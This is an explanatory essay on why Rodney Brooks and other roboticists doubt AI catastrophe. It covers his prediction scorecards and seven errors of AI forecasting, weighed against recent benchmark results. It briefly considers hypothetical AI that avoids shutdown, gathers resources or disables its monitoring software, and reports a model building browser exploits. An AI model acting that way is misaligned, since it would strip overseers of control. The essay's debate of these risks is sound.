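# Roboticists' skepticism of AI catastrophe and Rodney Brooks's public prediction scorecards

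## Which roboticists doubt AI catastrophe, and what exactly do they doubt?

Rodney Brooks is the most prominent of a loose group of roboticists who think fears of an AI catastrophe are premature. He is a former director of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of iRobot, which created the Roomba vacuum cleaner. These roboticists argue, largely from their experience building robots, that machines still handle the physical world badly and that a technology that works in the laboratory usually takes decades to spread. Brooks adds that people who see a machine do one impressive thing tend to assume it has abilities that it lacks.

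On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the list had held up well and that he had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. The list has no predictions about catastrophe either way. His views on that are in his essays, talks and interviews.

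Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. In an essay on mistaken AI predictions, Brooks (2017) described a more demanding goal, an independent entity with an ongoing existence that operates in the world much as living beings do. A program could therefore outdo most people at desk work and still not be AGI in his sense. He also doesn't much like the term. In 2023 he wrote that general intelligence had been the field's aim since the 1955 proposal that gave AI its name, and that some researchers had launched "AGI" as a buzzword to market themselves.

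A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind today's chatbots and AI agents, is a neural network that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces its output by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. "Catastrophe" is broader, since people could also do enormous harm with AI they still control. Both ideas reached a wide audience in 2023. According to Brookings, an open letter that March asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, and two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brooks is skeptical of takeover but takes misuse by people seriously.

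### Brooks's career and his commercial interests

Brooks started graduate work in AI in January 1976 and took his doctorate at Stanford. He made his name at MIT in the late 1980s with small, insect-like walking robots, including the six-legged Genghis. Robots at the time usually built a detailed internal model of their surroundings and planned a path through it before moving. Brooks instead linked sensors to motors through layers of simple reflexes, so that his robots reacted directly to what was in front of them. Baker (2008), in *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, credited him with helping to shift the field away from top-down programming and traced the Roomba back to that work.

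Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. He told the writer Martin Ford that the company went through 14 failed business models before it found one that worked. It went on to sell bomb-disposal robots to the military and, by Brooks's count, 55 million cleaning robots to households. He is proudest of its response to the March 2011 tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Japan had a reputation for the world's most advanced robots, but the authorities couldn't get any into the plant, and iRobot shipped six of its own within 48 hours. Brooks told Ford that what the Japanese companies had was "great videos", and his distrust of robot demonstrations goes back at least to that episode.

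His next company, Rethink Robotics, founded in 2008, delivered thousands of robots named Baxter and Sawyer, humanoid from the waist up, to factories between 2012 and 2018. Brooks had been building humanoids since 1992. He has shown a slide from a 1998 talk and says its sales pitch is pretty much the one humanoid companies use now. His current company, Robust.AI, makes Carter, a wheeled robot for warehouses and factories that a worker can grab and push.

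This history gives him unusual authority on robots and also a stake in the argument. Robust.AI's wheeled machines compete for the kind of warehouse work that makers of humanoid robots hope to win, and the company has republished his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) on its own website. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks dismissed humanoid demonstrations as "theater" and contrasted Waymo's driverless taxis, which call on remote staff for help, with his own robots, which have no remote operators. His commercial stake is relevant to how he grades forecasts about humanoids and driverless cars.

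On catastrophe, Brooks has a different interest, since someone who sells robots would like the public not to fear them. His 2014 essay telling readers to relax about malevolent AI first appeared on Rethink's own site. Suspicion about his financial motives is not new. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human machines, a questioner asked him whether it was wise to develop AI in robots for the US government. Brooks answered that scientists had faced the question of military patrons since Leonardo da Vinci and that it wasn't specific to AI. In *The Panasonic Professor*, goatchurch (2007), the blogger who posted a transcript, attributed this answer to the source of Brooks's income. That may be unfair, and even if Brooks had a financial motive, his argument could still be right.

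### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Somebody who says "don't worry about an AI takeover" might mean that it cannot happen, that it is a long way off, that it would come on slowly enough for people to handle, or that worrying about it draws attention from problems that already exist. These claims are logically separate. How soon a takeover might begin doesn't determine how quickly it would unfold, and somebody could think the danger is real but still believe that existing problems should take priority.

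Brooks accepts that human-level AI is possible in principle. In a 2007 talk he spoke of the world changing before general intelligences appear, and added, "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'." He opened his contribution to *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, by stating that he is a machine and so is the reader. He argued that if brains follow rules, engineers could in principle reproduce those rules in silicon and steel, and he expected the result to have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. He still held this view in 2017, but allowed that people might not be clever enough to do it.

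Brooks comes much closer to saying "impossible" about particular disaster scenarios. In one well-known example, a machine told to make paper clips converts everything within reach into paper clips. Brooks replied that there would never be a program smart enough to subvert human society yet unable to understand the trouble it was causing. He called the idea of machines that actively hate people "even wronger". He accepts that people may one day build minds like their own, but denies that such minds would go wrong in the ways most often described. That denial needs another premise, because a machine could in principle know exactly what people object to and carry on anyway.

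Brooks has argued most insistently that a takeover is far off. In the essay republished as Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He reasoned that a machine would need much more than pattern recognition to be a threat. It would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, an understanding of people good enough to outwit them, and hands or other tools good enough to outdo theirs. He thought each of these was harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. In July 2018 he was still speaking of a hundred, two hundred or five hundred years.

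In his 2014 essay, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, with a strong tendency to say 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. Brooks concluded that nobody knows and everybody is guessing. That is a fair reading, but if it discredits "twenty years", it also undermines much of the essay's own confidence in "centuries". A participant in the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* agreed with Brooks that such AI was probably far off but still saw reason for concern, because a lot of safety work remained to be done.

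Brooks has also argued since at least 2007 that advanced AI will arrive gradually. That year he gave a talk called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", using "singularity" to mean the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. He complained that Hollywood imagines it by adding one new thing to the present world. He suggested it could instead come through household robots that look after people, or through brain implants descended from cochlear implants. By the time machines caught up, people might have changed so much that there was no clear "us" and "them", and nobody might notice the moment. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* gives a similar account of the talk. The abstract of his 2008 Spectrum article, *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, also rejects a sudden technological "big bang" in favor of AI that evolves in symbiosis with people. In 2017 he gave the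 argument its best-known form, saying that merely annoying machines would come first, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, all before any murderous superintelligence.

According to the summary of *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an episode of Russ Roberts's economics podcast EconTalk, Brooks suggested that truly intelligent robots will take much longer to develop than people expect, which gives people time to adapt. By August 2026 he was writing that a technology needs essentially a human lifetime to spread widely enough to reshape the world's economy. That claim is about how fast people adopt a technology, but his reassurance about takeover also depends on the technology improving slowly.

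Not everyone who accepts the gradual picture finds it comforting. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the passage about grumpy machines with approval and agreed that new security risks would appear long before the machines arrived. But he wrote that people should still worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics.

Finally, Brooks objects that fear of AI catastrophe distracts people from more likely dangers. In 2014 he called worry about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". Around 2018 he told Ford he would rather people worried about security and privacy above all. Ordinary life had come to depend on long chains of insecure digital systems, and he thought states, criminals or lone hackers were much more likely to exploit these than a self-aware AI was to do something willful. He has also taken military robots seriously. In 2007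 he said it was time for the Geneva Conventions to include rules on robots that choose their own targets. By the time of the Ford interview he was arguing that laws should forbid particular acts rather than the underlying technology. He also saw a possible benefit in military robots, since a robot can risk letting an enemy shoot first, unlike a frightened 19-year-old soldier.

Brooks shows the same priorities in his recent writing on LLMs. In January 2026 he predicted that over the following decade companies would surround these models with a great deal of machinery to constrain them, because without it they produce plausible falsehoods, such as the invented precedents that lawyers have cited in briefs. Roboticists aren't alone in this complaint. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie also warned that a focus on extinction in the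 distant future may keep society from dealing with the harms AI does now. This complaint is only as strong as the claim that the danger is distant, because if takeover were close, attention to it would hardly be a distraction.

### No number for catastrophe

Brooks doesn't attach a probability to catastrophe in any of these essays, talks and interviews. He comes closest in his answer to Ford, who asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI. Brooks said 2200 and added that it was just a guess. That leaves a 50 percent chance of AGI before 2200, and how much of it falls within the lifetime of people now living depends on how uncertain he is about the date, which he didn't say. He also didn't say how likely a disaster would be once AGI existed. He described machines taking over as "way in the future", which is compatible with a chance this century of one in a million or one in twenty.

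Brooks has sometimes described who is worried instead of giving a number. When asked in 2017 about Elon Musk's view that AI is an existential threat, he said that people who hold this view, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, don't work in AI (*Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again*, 2017). He seems to have repeated the point on EconTalk a year later, because a listener, Robert Wiblin, quoted it in the comments and listed counterexamples. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; and the researchers Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah.

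Wiblin also cited a survey of researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Other commenters found some support for Brooks in the same survey, working out that 63 percent of respondents thought the safety problem Russell had described was less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. But Brooks weakened his case by saying that nobody who works in AI shares the worry, which was false when he said it.

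The best-known attempt to classify Brooks's views came in the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. For IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, Eliza Strickland and Glenn Zorpette went through the public statements of 22 AI experts and used their own judgment to mark each expert yes, no or maybe on whether LLMs pointed toward AGI and whether AGI threatened civilization. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight of the 22 were classed as believing that LLMs could lead to AGI and four as believing that AGI could lead to doomsday. On the first question, Strickland and Zorpette placed Brooks and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, at opposite ends of the range. Yudkowsky saw GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was near, whereas Brooks held that the world was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years earlier. His reason, which he had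 given the magazine in remarks that Futurism repeated, was that an LLM has no underlying model of the world and only correlates language with language.

The table is a useful record of opinion at the time of GPT-4, but it isn't evidence about later systems. Its format also hides differences that matter here, because an expert who thinks catastrophe is impossible gets the same "no" as one who expects it in 300 years or one who trusts people to cope.

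### Other roboticists

Other roboticists share Brooks's skepticism, but they don't all doubt the same thing. In a 2014 Guardian article, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, Alan Winfield, a British roboticist known for his work on robot ethics, disputed the belief that machines will grow ever cleverer until they overwhelm humanity. The summary printed with the article reads "They're wrong" about people who hold that belief. Gill Pratt, then a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, dismissed talk of killer robots, saying that people should be more afraid of smartphones and of whoever can get into them. The Robot Report paired his remarks with Brooks's comment that AI systems are narrow tools with no intentions of their own. Pratt's objection is that killer robots distract people from other dangers, while Winfield doubts that runaway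 machine intelligence will happen at all.

Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, is a milder case. He has long promoted the word "multiplicity", meaning mixed groups of people and machines that solve problems together, as an alternative to "singularity". In a September 2026 interview, *Combining cultures, from code to canvas* (Scallan, 2026), he explained why he doubts that robots will soon follow the path of chatbots. He estimated that there are 10 to 100 years' worth of data for training robots, compared with about 100,000 years' worth on the internet for language models. By those figures, robots have at least a thousand times less training data, which is a strong reason to expect general-purpose robots to lag behind chatbots. The shortage doesn't bear directly on what software might do without a body, and Goldberg didn't offer it as an argument about catastrophe.

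Other roboticists have expected machines to catch up with people fairly soon. One is Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who gave his name to the observation that skills easy for people are often the hardest for machines. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), he forecast that by 2050 robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. This did not dismay him, and in his 1988 book *Mind Children* he had already described such machines as humanity's "mind children". Moravec and Brooks agreed about how hard perception and movement are for machines, but they disagreed about how much additional computing power would help. Moravec treated computing power as the main measure of progress. Brooks replied in the 2014 essay that aircraft learned to perch because people worked out the mathematics of how a wing stalls, not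 because they applied more computation to flying.

At least one roboticist, Benjamin Kuipers, wrote in *What about the Singularity?* that on some days the technologies he works with "scare the daylights out of me". He was scared by the speed of electronics, which runs six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain's own machinery, although he noted that the brain makes up some of the difference by doing vastly more at once. He imagined his laboratory finishing a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everybody going off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. At the lower of his figures, and ignoring the brain's parallelism, the machine would have had nearly 8,000 years to think by Monday morning. In this scenario, people don't get to practice on a long series of annoying, grumpy and belligerent machines first.

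## What are the "seven deadly sins" of AI prediction?

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks explained why he thought people get AI wrong. He posted the long essay on 7 September, nearly four months before his dated forecasts, and MIT Technology Review published a shortened version in October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He was irritated partly by a news story claiming that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to the story, the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from one million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were doing that work and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration of robots doing it.

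Brooks sorted the predictions he disliked into four kinds. Some people expected AGI soon. Others expected the singularity, which he described here as AI becoming better than people at AI research and then improving itself beyond what people could foresee. A third group feared very capable machines whose values didn't match human ones, and a fourth feared machines that would come to hate people and destroy them. He thought all seven errors distorted all four kinds of prediction, but he marked which kinds each error distorted most.

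| Error | What people get wrong | Predictions it distorts most |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | They expect too much of a technology soon and too little later | All four |
| Imagining magic | They assume that an unknown technology has no limits | Singularity, mismatched values, hostile machines |
| Performance versus competence | They infer broad ability from one good result | AGI, singularity, mismatched values |
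| Suitcase words | They take a word like "learn" to mean the same for machines as for people | AGI, singularity |
| Exponentials | They assume that fast growth will continue | AGI and, above all, the singularity |
| Hollywood scenarios | They add one new machine to an otherwise unchanged world | Mismatched values, hostile machines |
| Speed of deployment | They expect factories and cars to change as fast as websites | Singularity, mismatched values, hostile machines |

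People still use the list. In January 2025, the former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2025) drew on the 2017 essay to explain why so many AI predictions had failed. He also quoted Brooks's recent statements that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or hand physical work to humanoid robots.

Brooks recommended checking any pundit's argument against the seven errors, and wrote that he could always find two, three or four of them. But a bias in someone's thinking doesn't make their conclusion false. A person who fears AI only because of films could still be right. To refute an argument, Brooks has to show that its conclusion doesn't follow or that one of its premises is wrong, and some items on his list help him do that much more than others.

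### Overestimating and underestimating

Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 so that it could place bombs precisely. It nearly canceled the program several times and first used GPS in combat in 1991. Brooks wrote that people would now be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead" without GPS, which helps to synchronize the American electrical grid and determines which seeds go into which part of a field.

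Brooks thought AI was being oversold for the third time, after earlier bouts in the 1960s and the 1980s. That was reasonable as a warning, but Amara didn't say how long the short run lasts, and Brooks asked how long the long term is. Without a number, almost any history fits, because a disappointing technology can be described as still in its short run and a successful one as having reached its long run.

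Amara's law is little comfort about AI catastrophe. If Amara was right, people underestimate what AI will eventually do, and Brooks agreed that they probably do. In his own example, GPS, people came to depend for food and warmth on a system built for aiming bombs. Someone who worries about losing control of AI over the next fifty years could cite the same example.

### Imagining magic

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. To illustrate this, Brooks imagined bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. Newton watches a film on it, reads his own annotated copy of the *Principia* and sees it do arithmetic very quickly. Because he doesn't know how it works, he can't tell what its limits are. He might assume that it works forever, as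 a prism does, and not guess that it needs charging. Since it makes light without fire, he might also think it could turn lead into gold.

Brooks said he regularly ran into Newton's problem when he debated AGI. People told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. "That is not an argument," he replied. Nobody knew how to build AGI, so nobody knew its properties, and people debating it soon treated them as unlimited. He called such claims faith-based because nobody could ever refute them. He has a point, because nobody can check a claim if its defender answers every proposed obstacle with "it will be smart enough to get around that."

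The main reply is that people can reason about a system's goals and advantages without knowing its design. Whatever long-term aim a machine is pursuing, it will usually do worse if somebody switches it off and better if it has more money and computers. A capable planner would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, regardless of its design.

The same goes for advantages. Software is easy to copy, and electronics run far faster than nerve cells, which scared Kuipers. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Newton wasn't as helpless as Brooks made him out to be. After watching the phone multiply, he could sensibly have concluded that it would beat any clerk in England at arithmetic, and he would have been wrong only in supposing that it had no limits.

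Brooks would likely answer that this reply assumes what is in dispute, because it starts with a machine that has lasting aims and plans toward them in the real world. In 2017 he saw no such machine and no real idea of how to build one. He would probably also repeat his objection to the paper-clip story, that such a clever machine would understand the trouble it was causing.

Brooks also answered researchers who wanted mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. He pointed out that people have lived and worked with horses for thousands of years without needing such a proof, even though a horse is an autonomous agent with its own desires and superhuman strength. He also thought that proof was a vain hope, since large teams working for years couldn't prove that hackers would never break into a 1,000-line program.

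Brooks's point about missing machines was much stronger in 2017 than it is now. AI agents already carry out long tasks with little supervision, although their aims mostly last only as long as the task. His objection to the paper-clip story still overlooks that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it. The comparison with horses doesn't help him much either, because no horse could out-plan its rider, and people worry that AI could out-plan them. Someone who fears AI could also take his fact about the 1,000-line program as grounds for alarm.

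So the charge of magic refutes people who treat AGI's power as boundless, but not the more careful argument from goals and advantages. It is still fair to expect anyone making that argument to describe the machine's limits as well as its strengths.

### Performance versus competence

Brooks argued that people can't reliably judge a machine's general competence from a single performance. They judge one another this way all the time, and it mostly works. For example, a visitor who gets clear directions from a stranger in a foreign city will happily ask the same person how to pay for the bus.

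Brooks's example is a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anybody who can say what the photo shows can presumably say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether a person can eat one, how many people play at once, whether a three-month-old can play and whether today's weather is suitable. The image-labeling systems of 2017 could produce the caption, but Brooks wrote that they had "no chance" of answering these questions. They couldn't answer questions at all, and they had no knowledge of what a person is or that parks are usually outside.

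That described the labelers accurately, but it was a poor prediction of later systems. Leading models now answer questions about photos in words. Five of the six Frisbee questions can be answered without the photo, using ordinary knowledge about Frisbees and babies that is common in the models' training text. The sixth requires looking at the sky in the photo. Researchers who want to find questions that current models get wrong have to write much trickier ones.

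Brooks also wrote that, in 2017, no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a test that shows how far AI has advanced since then. GLM 5.3, a freely available model, worked backward from security fixes for the Firefox browser to the weaknesses behind them, then built working attacks on six recent versions without human input, for about $1,000 each.

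Some of the gap between performance and competence remains. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it by testing 18 models several times on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

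The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family. On a much stricter measure, a model passes a family only if it gets all four versions right every time. The five best averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Weaker models were far less consistent. For one of them, the share of families it could solve within four tries was 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

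So when a leading model gets one of these questions wrong, it could usually have gotten it right. A person who can count the mugs in a picture today can count them tomorrow, so it's natural to assume the same of a model after seeing one correct answer. That assumption is a milder form of the mistake Brooks described, since these models do have the ability but don't use it every time.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest groups of errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31 percent) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

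These figures make the models look worse than they are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for mistakes. They kept a starting question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. Even rare mistakes matter in long tasks, though, as Rojas pointed out. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and never checks its work has a slightly less than even chance of getting 23 steps right in a row.

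Tests on office work support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether the models could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models in a new round, including the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group would expect of an employee.

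Models also seem to judge things somewhat differently from people. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people on published psychology experiments and found that the models' judgments were overconfident and varied too little. Two leading models from different companies tended to fail on the same experiments, so the problem probably isn't specific to one system.

Brooks's warning applies equally to people who find AI unimpressive. A person who couldn't count coffee mugs wouldn't be much use at advanced mathematics, but Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped make machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Neither AI's success in mathematics nor its failure to count coffee mugs is enough to show whether it could secretly organize a seizure of power.

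### Suitcase words

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the term "suitcase word" for a word that carries many meanings. Brooks's main example is "learning". Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a new tune, and neither is much like what a computer does. But when people hear that a machine has learned something, they picture a person learning it.

In a companion essay on machine learning, Brooks described a tic-tac-toe machine that the British researcher Donald Michie built in 1960 out of about 300 matchboxes. Each box represented one position on the board and held beads, with a different color for each possible move. An operator found the box for the current position, took out a bead without looking and made the matching move. If the machine lost, the operator threw away the beads from that game. If the game was a draw, the operator put each bead back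 with one more of the same color, and if the machine won, with three more. This made successful moves more likely, and the machine gradually got better.

It's fair to call this learning, but the matchboxes contained no idea of three in a row, so what the machine learned about blocking a diagonal didn't help it block a column. Brooks thought the celebrated systems of 2017 had much the same weakness. He visited DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten one of the world's best Go players, and asked how it would have done if the organizers had enlarged the board from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. He guessed that the human champions would have adapted. His hosts laughed and told him that their program would have failed completely even on an 18 by 18 board.

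Some of this is now out of date. In 2017 Brooks could say that machine learning needed special training data and a custom structure for every new problem. A single LLM can now translate, program and do mathematics without anyone rebuilding it for each task.

"Learning" is still a misleading word for some of what these models do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in July that used a complex board game to see whether AI improves with experience. The results suggested that it struggles to. Yet in October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. That improvement probably came mostly from new models replacing old ones, whereas a person would have improved by playing.

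Brooks listed 22 verbs that mean far less when applied to machines than to people. They include "reason", "plan" and "intend", which come up constantly in arguments about AI takeover. An argument fails if it starts from "plan" in a thin technical sense and concludes that a machine will scheme as a person would. But many fears don't depend on the human sense of these words. If a program disables the software that monitors it, the people relying on that software have a problem whether or not the program "intended" anything.

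Brooks's comparison with flight illustrates the same difficulty. He wrote that people fly, but not like birds, and that using the word "fly" for both makes it easy to miss how different they are. That's true, but an airliner can still cross an ocean faster than any bird. Likewise, a machine that does something differently from people may do it worse or much better.

### Exponentials

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a microchip would double every year. He extrapolated ten years ahead from four data points. The growth lasted about fifty years, although the doubling time gradually stretched to more than two years. Brooks explained that chips could shrink for so long because a circuit only has to register whether a charge is present. Engineers could repeatedly halve the number of electrons without changing the answer, until quantum effects interfered.

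Brooks argued that Moore's law had taught people to expect exponential growth everywhere. That expectation can be wrong because growth hits a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or the process was never exponential.

Brooks illustrated the loss of demand with Apple's iPod. When he ran a large laboratory at MIT and had to raise money, he used to show sponsors how much iPod storage about $400 would buy. In the MIT Technology Review version of the essay, the figure rises from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He extended the trend to 2017 and got 160,000 gigabytes.

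That doesn't follow from those dates. To get from 160 to 160,000 gigabytes in ten years, storage has to double every year:

160 × 2¹⁰ = 163,840

The table shows four doublings in five years, or one every 15 months. At that rate there would be only eight doublings in the next ten years:

160 × 2⁸ = 40,960

So the extrapolation should have come to about 41,000 gigabytes. The mistake is only in the shortened version. In his original post, Brooks gave the same five sizes for 2003 to 2007, one per year, which makes 160,000 correct.

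Brooks's point holds with either figure. The top iPhone in 2017 had 256 gigabytes, so the trend overestimated storage by a factor of 160 using the corrected figure and by more than 600 using his own. Brooks attributed this to people no longer paying for more space once an iPod could hold all their music. The comparison is imperfect because the 2007 iPod had a small hard drive and the iPhone used memory chips, but adjusting for that would not make the forecast accurate.

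Moore's law is a much weaker example for Brooks's argument. Moore extrapolated ten years ahead, to 1975. A skeptic that year could have given all three of Brooks's reasons for expecting the growth to stop, but it continued for another forty years.

Brooks thought that progress in AI had never been exponential. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had suddenly improved many AI systems, and people expected similar gains to keep arriving regularly. He replied that deep learning had taken thirty years to develop, that nobody had seen it coming and that it was "an isolated event". He said there might be other such events, but no law determined how often they would happen.

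Events since then have mostly gone against him. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a similar acceleration, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dated it to April 2024.

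OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of roughly 17 points a year. The previous record was 169. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the new score was above the earlier trend but cautioned that it was a single data point.

The index starts in December 2021, so it doesn't go back to 2017, and its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A chart from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, covers a longer period, from 2012 to 2025. It shows AI passing the human level on several tests, while AI agents were still below it at operating a computer.

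Brooks could reasonably say that progress has come in jumps. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a record length of time, and the reasoning models look rather like another of his isolated events. Whether the growth counts as exponential also depends on the measure. Growth on the index is close to a straight line. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to half. Epoch AI gets a roughly straight line only by taking the logarithm of that length, so the length itself has been growing exponentially.

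Still, the people Brooks criticized expected AI to keep improving at a regular pace, and so far they have been closer to right than he has.

He also said that AI had no physical process behind it like the shrinking of circuits. Spending on computers now plays a similar role. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Brooks's three reasons are useful for judging whether that trend will last. Chip factories and power stations have physical limits, and investors may decide that they've spent enough. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023.

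This argument against the singularity refutes the inference that growth will stay fast forever because it has been fast so far. But few predictions of danger depend on endless growth. If AI is already close to being dangerous, a few more years of the present trend would be enough, and we can't tell whether this exponential will stop in time just from knowing that all exponentials stop eventually.

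### Hollywood scenarios and the speed of deployment

In *Bicentennial Man* and *Blade Runner*, the filmmakers added one astonishing invention and left the rest of the world as they knew it. In the first film, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In the second, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a woman.

Brooks accused people who fear AI of doing the same, and of forgetting the annoying and grumpy machines that he expected to come first. This is a good objection to any story in which a superintelligence suddenly appears and catches everybody unprepared. It's weaker against a story in which things go wrong partly because people have had AI around for years, have come to trust it and have handed over much of the running of their companies and governments. Whether danger would build up that gradually depends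 on how AI improves, so we can't settle it by comparing films.

Brooks made a version of the same mistake. He called the paper-clip machine a "nutty fantasy" partly because he expected factories to still need people for decades to deal with the physical wiring. He was adding a superhuman AI to the factories of 2017 without considering how that AI, or earlier ones, might have changed the wiring.

His remark about wiring comes from the last item on the list, the speed of deployment. A website can change its software every hour at almost no cost, and Brooks thought this had misled people in the software business about how fast factories, cars and houses can change. He was talking mainly about hardware, but an AI that works through computers people already own can spread at a pace much closer to the website's.

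## Why do roboticists think a body matters?

Besides the slow replacement of hardware, roboticists have a more basic reason to expect machines to struggle in the physical world. Much of what people do without thinking, such as crossing a cluttered room or finding a key in a pocket, is extremely hard for machines. Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this in *Mind Children*, where he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had an immensely long time to evolve seeing and moving, so people do both superbly without noticing the effort, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

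In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg used the paradox to explain why people overrate robots. They see a computer win at Go and assume that picking up a wine glass is easier. But a robot has to perceive exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them correctly, and Goldberg said that no robot could do this. Brooks made a similar comparison in January 2026, saying that a four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle and that a nine-year-old could do nearly all of a delivery driver's job if the packages were light enough.

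The paradox is a useful warning, but it isn't a general law. Chess and walking come to mind because they make a surprising pair, but many other tasks don't fit the pattern. Adding up a column of figures is easy for a schoolchild and easier for a machine, and neither can predict next year's share prices. Some tasks have also stopped fitting, since phones can now recognize a dog in a photo and understand speech, which used to be standard examples of what a child could do and a computer couldn't.

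Moravec's explanation has a problem too. If older skills were always harder to engineer, walking should be harder for robots than using tools, because animals walked long before any of them had hands like ours. Instead, walking has proved easier. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, wrote that simulated practice works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The difficulty of handling objects seems to have more to do with the physics of contact than with how recently the skill evolved.

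### Situated and embodied robots

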